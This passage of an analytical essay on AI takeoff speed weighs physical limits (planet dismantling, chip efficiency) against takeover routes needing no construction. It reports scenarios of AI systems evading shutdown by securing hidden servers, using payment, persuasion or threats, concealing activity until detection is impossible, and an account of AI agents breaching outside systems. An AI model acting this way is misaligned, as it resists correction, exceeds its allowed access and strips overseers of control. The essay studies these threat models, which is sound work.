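The figure of 100 megajoules depends on the type of design and is not a law of physics. Eric Drexler estimated that nearly reversible chemical processes might release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. At that efficiency, the heat-limited period would last only about 28 hours with 4 kelvin of warming. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve that efficiency and thought early machines would be far more wasteful.

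He also described a faster disaster that needs much less material. Airborne robots made from carbon in the atmosphere and powered by sunlight could multiply until they blocked out the Sun. Starting from one robot, this could take two days, and the sky would go from 1 percent covered to completely dark in only three and a half hours. The robots would weigh about 370 million tonnes, a tiny fraction of the biosphere's mass, and would add little heat because they would run on sunlight already reaching the Earth.

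This is well within Vinge's 100 hours, so physics doesn't rule out every drastic material change in a hard takeoff. But the calculation leaves out the time the robots would take to spread. It also starts with a working robot, and Freitas expected that designing one would take a long, deliberate effort. Max More had already granted that his argument about slow physical change would fail if such machinery came first.

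### The energy to move a planet

Vinge joked about a mountain range that went missing soon after the singularity. A range 100 kilometres long, 20 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre high on average weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Lifting it by a kilometre takes 5 × 10¹⁹ joules, or about a month of the world's present energy use, not counting the energy needed to break up the rock. Physics allows this to be done in 100 hours, but it would take about seven times the world's present power supply, which is far beyond any mining company.

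Taking the whole Earth apart is a different matter. Each piece has to escape the gravity of everything that remains, and for a planet of uniform density the total energy is

*U* = 3*GM*²/5*R* ≈ 2.2 × 10³² joules

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Earth's mass and *R* is its radius. The Sun gives off this much energy in about a week, but the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take some 40 million years to supply it. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans, by far the largest energy store that Nachtrieb and Smith list, would provide only about 7 percent. To finish in 100 hours, a superintelligence would need 1.6 times the Sun's entire output.

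Whether taking a planet apart takes a week or 40 million years depends on how much of the Sun's light someone can collect. Almost all of that light misses the Earth, so collecting it requires an enormous area of equipment in space. Even a superintelligence that knew exactly how to do the job would have to build the collectors before it had enough energy to make much progress.

### Taking Mercury apart

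Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, examined how such equipment could help to build itself. They found that a civilisation would need no more than about six hours of the Sun's energy output to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. To collect that energy, they proposed turning Mercury into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun.

Dismantling Mercury takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much in 79 minutes, but the sunlight that falls on Mercury would take about 340,000 years to provide it. Armstrong and Sandberg propose a feedback loop to shorten this time. Solar panels power machines that mine rock and launch it into space, where factories make it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, so the machines can launch rock faster.

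Their calculation assumes that robots do all the work and start with one square kilometre of panels. A third of the sunlight the collectors catch becomes useful power at Mercury, and a tenth of that power goes into launching rock. Half the rock is suitable for collectors, and processing it and putting the finished collectors in orbit takes five years. Under these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

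The five-year delay largely determines this timetable. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a square metre of collector provides enough energy in a year to launch the material for about 134 more. If new collectors started work at once, their total area would double every two days, and the 55 doublings needed would take less than four months. With a five-year wait, Binder's formula for construction delays gives a doubling time of about eight and a half months. With a one-year wait, the doubling time would be about ten weeks, and the project would take roughly a decade.

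The 31-year figure therefore depends more on engineering than on physics. Armstrong and Sandberg called their assumptions conservative, and five years per batch is certainly slow for an advanced robot industry. But they also assumed automation that nobody has yet built and a working mine on Mercury at the start.

Heat could make taking Mercury apart much slower. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged worries about cooling the planet's core but left the problem out of their timetable. Suppose that a tenth of the launch energy turns into heat on Mercury during the last four years. If the surface had to radiate all of that heat, it would become hotter than 4,000 kelvin, hot enough to boil iron. The departing rock could carry the heat away instead, leaving about 500 kelvin hotter than it was in the ground. The machines would then have to handle very hot rock, which seems possible but makes the timetable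 look less conservative.

### How much more computing a watt can do

Computers produce heat too. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Most computer circuits erase information all the time. As *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains, an AND gate that outputs 0 "forgets" its exact inputs, because three different pairs of inputs give the same answer.

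Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. One 16-bit calculation on an H100 uses as much energy as erasing about 250 million bits at the limit. But practical chips can't reach the limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to work reliably. Each calculation switches many transistors, and chips also spend energy charging the wires between them.

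Combining these energy requirements, they estimate that the best possible chips of the present kind would be about 200 times as efficient as the H100, though this is quite uncertain and a range of 40 to 1,000 times would be reasonable. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. The estimate excludes *reversible computing*, in which a circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. Such circuits could avoid Landauer's limit, so 200 times isn't the most that physics allows.

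Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, a share that Nachtrieb and Smith attribute to AI. If H100s did all of that computing, replacing them with chips at Ho and colleagues' limit would give 200 times as much computing for the same power. Using all the world's electricity would raise the gain to nearly 14,000 times, without adding any heat to the planet. Someone would still have to manufacture the chips, so these gains could extend a takeoff that lasted years but not one that lasted hours.

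A fast capability takeoff may not need more power than one large data centre uses. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence at that power. A one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest now operating, draws as much power as 50 million brains and warms the Earth directly by about half a millionth of a kelvin. Nobody knows how much more power a greatly superhuman mind would need, but it could be thousands of times less efficient than a brain and still fit in one building.

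Physics therefore tightly limits how fast a planet can be reorganised but hardly constrains the speed of a capability takeoff. Someone who doubts that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in 100 hours has to argue from the difficulty of the research and how long experiments and training take.

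## How much could change before anything new is built

A four-day transition has to work with what already exists, because four days is too short to build a factory or power station. Billions of computers already share one network, banks move money within seconds, and billions of people do physical work for whoever pays them. An AI that could direct enough of these computers, money and people might change who controls the world while moving very little matter.

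In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Nick Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could change the world very quickly even without nanotechnology. He expected it to reshape the world according to its values, and he pictured the future as a small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people are likely to hold when they build it. Once events are on a track, they follow it to the end, so the change might last. On this view, the decisive moment comes when someone settles the superintelligence's values, which requires no construction, even if the reshaping then takes centuries.

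Max More thought the need for money and cooperation would keep a superintelligence from moving faster than the people and companies around it. A company may take ten years to reorganise around a new technology, but one employee can accept a payment or approve a transfer in a minute. His argument is therefore strong if the superintelligence wants to rebuild the economy, but much weaker if it only needs a few hundred people to do ordinary things.

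### Copies, money and hired hands

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued that existing assets might be enough for AI to overthrow humanity, even if it is no cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he supposed that people keep building AI systems and that these systems work together against humanity. He asked whether they could succeed, leaving aside why they would want to.

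He assumed that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing that went into training could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. In 100 hours, 300 million copies could do as much work as 15 million people do in a year of 2,000 working hours. Chan and colleagues' more recent figure for OpenAI, 20 million researchers, is about a fifteenth as large, but it would still be an enormous workforce.

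Because people could try to switch the computers off, Karnofsky expected the AIs to look first for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could operate safe from shutdown. They might use payment, persuasion or threats to get people to rent servers and buildings for them, or they might secretly use a company's own machines while seeming to do their normal jobs. From there they could recruit more helpers, earn more money and break into other computer systems.

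Karnofsky gave no timetable, and his main scenario wouldn't fit into 100 hours. It begins with companies spreading AI through the economy, and most of the AIs behave well while their numbers grow. The AIs start the takeover with existing assets but don't finish it with those alone, since the later stages include factories that make robots and weapons. The stage in between is the most likely to be quick. Karnofsky compared it to a revolution, in which people who have waited for years start fighting soon after they see a chance to win. This is close to Vinge's avalanche, which builds up slowly and then slides all at once.

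Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that companies might choose to put AI in charge of fleets of robots, but that a superintelligence might not need robots at all. A couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. The first physical step could therefore be small, but the assistants would still be making something new, and their pace would be limited by their own hands and by whatever they were growing.

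In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan described the western economy as an ocean of minds in which people and companies constantly join up for new purposes and separate again. His example was the Second World War, when they formed a huge war machine, most of which dissolved back into civilian firms afterwards. The same people did very different work because they had new orders and contracts. An AI that gave the orders could use this flexibility too, although the wartime conversion took months or years even though governments pushed hard.

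### Persuasion and access in 2026

An AI that relies on people has to get them to cooperate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current systems can change people's minds. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders gained relative to the comparison group, and how many more the AI gained than they did.

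| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two four-hour coaching sessions, which included practice against the AI, they still did worse than the AI.

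The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This looks like Vinge's weak superhumanity, a mind that does what people do but much faster, with little sign that the AI understands persuasion more deeply.

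Speed still matters for a short takeoff. In 100 hours, one copy holding one conversation at a time could complete about 430 of these 14-minute conversations, so roughly 14 million copies could talk to every adult on Earth. In practice, most people would not take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they note that platforms can block an AI's messages and that people have limited attention.

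The AI could also get people to act, at least when little was at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

But most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. Agreeing a little more with a policy, or giving 21 pence to charity, is also a much smaller step than helping an AI against one's own employer or government.

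These averages may still understate what an AI could do in a takeover. If the transition took only a few days, the persuasion wouldn't need to last months. An AI that could approach millions of people would also need only the few most willing to help. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far an AI moves people on average, not how often it could find one person in ten thousand who would do something serious for it.

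In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents also reached computer systems outside the company within days, according to OpenAI's August report on their attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents after tracing the attack to them. To gain lasting control, an AI would have to keep its access after people had discovered the attack and started trying to remove the AI.

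### What could stop it

OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out, which is longer than a hard takeoff by Vinge's definition. Defenders who need a week to identify an attacker could stop a takeover that lasts months, but they might be too late for one that lasts four days.

Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but doubted that people would respond to them in time. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. In a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would expect to be caught, so it would wait until it could hide everything. People would then see no small failed takeovers before the successful one. The Hugging Face attack counts somewhat against this, since those agents acted even though they couldn't escape notice. However, they may have had no larger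 plan to protect by waiting.

An AI also needs people to keep it running. *Memetic Judo #2*, a blog post, disputes the objection that an AI would probably not turn against people while it depended on them for its servers and electricity. A commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI responded to a similar point, that few if any robots can repair power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. The commenter thought robots would soon be able to, and suggested banning such robots so that computers would still need people.

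"Soon" is probably too optimistic. Even Denain and Rivière's higher estimate, ten million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, is tiny beside the billions of people who do physical work. An AI that killed or badly disrupted those people in the next few years would soon lose its power supply. But an AI's dependence on people is a much weaker protection against loss of control. Rulers have always depended on the farmers and soldiers they ruled. Engineers would keep repairing power lines if someone paid them, especially if they didn't know the money came from an AI. They could stop an AI by refusing to work, but only if enough of them knew what was happening and refused together.

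If many companies and governments have capable AI, their systems might also detect and resist an AI that tries to seize control. Karnofsky replied that this balance of power offers no protection if the AIs cooperate against people. He assumed they would, but gave little reason to expect it from systems that different companies have trained for different purposes. Such systems would also have to find each other and reach an agreement without alerting their owners. If a single AI made millions of copies of itself, the copies could cooperate more easily because they would probably share the same goals.

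Finally, a plan may fail because nobody has tried it before. More pointed out that even a very fast mind has to run experiments and wait for the results. This is a serious problem for any plan that needs a new organism or machine, particularly if a failed test would reveal the plan. It matters less for a plan that uses bank transfers, emails and rented servers, because people have already tested and documented these. An AI could also try thousands of messages on different people and quickly learn which ones work. But nobody can rehearse the collapse of a government or a whole country's response to an emergency, so even a plan that needs no new technology could go wrong on the first attempt.

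### Measuring output or control

If an AI took control without building anything, economic statistics might not show it. Hal Finney, who expected new ideas to appear faster than society could adopt them, suspected in 1998 that economic growth might be the wrong measure of progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used growth to define a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now.

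A comment on the blog post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how to apply this. Suppose that AI can replace people perfectly and that its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do. Over that year, AI output rises from one unit to three while people's output stays at one, so the total goes from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced only 1/81 as much as people, so the total roughly doubled over those four years, and the takeoff just about counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the total would rise by only about an eighth in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

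Christiano expected a slow takeoff because before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that economic growth could stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He gave the example of vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour helps very little if approval and manufacturing take most of the time. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises a similar concern, that governments might keep powerful AI from changing housing or medicine.

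Christiano's reasoning is more convincing when companies sell AI freely and customers can use it at once, and Yudkowsky's when regulation or secrecy keeps AI out of use. AI can also take years to enter the economy even when anyone can buy it, as its slow spread among American firms shows.

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), proposed measuring the *point of no return* instead of GDP. This is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and it could happen years before economic growth speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, so it would hardly affect world output. But a political faction could afford one as an adviser, and it might come to control the faction. An AI might not even need to rule anyone if it could persuade the authorities to ignore the people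 warning about it, because it would then have time to do everything else.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output grew no faster than it had for centuries. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. This is reasonable evidence that control can change hands before output accelerates, but poor evidence for a hard takeoff. Cortés needed two years to conquer Mexico, about 175 times as long as Vinge's 100 hours, and Europeans took two centuries for the rest. The conquest also required building many ships, ports and forts, even though this construction hardly shows up in world output.

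Kokotajlo called his arguments inconclusive and accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. The following imagined timeline, which starts with world output at 100, shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

| Time since AI reached human level | What has happened | World output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | AI is far more capable than any person | 100 |
| 30 days | AI has enough money, helpers and hidden servers that people can no longer shut it down | 100 |
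| 2 years | Companies use AI widely, but people still do the physical work | 108 |
| 6 years | Robots work in most large factories | 220 |
| 7 years | Robots build most new factories | 330 |
| 8 years | Robots do almost all physical work | 700 |

Judged by capability, this is a hard takeoff, because AI goes from human level to far beyond it in four days. By Christiano's measure it is a slow takeoff, because output doubles over four years, between the second year and the sixth, before it first doubles in a single year, between the seventh and the eighth. Someone watching only economic growth would notice nothing unusual until years after people had lost control.

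Conversely, a takeoff can be slow by Kokotajlo's standards, because people get plenty of warning, but fast by Christiano's. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI improves in public for years and frightens everyone, but output stays near its usual trend because companies take so long to deploy it. By the time they finish, far more advanced machines exist, and growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent.

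Economists can measure output, but Kokotajlo preferred a measure of what matters, even an imprecise one. His point of no return is the hardest event in the timeline to locate. For years after the thirtieth day, people still run the power stations, drive the trucks and replace the servers, so in principle they could still stop the AI by refusing to work. They have lost control for good only if robots take over that work before people refuse together. Nobody could know on the thirtieth day whether that would happen, and perhaps not in the sixth year either.
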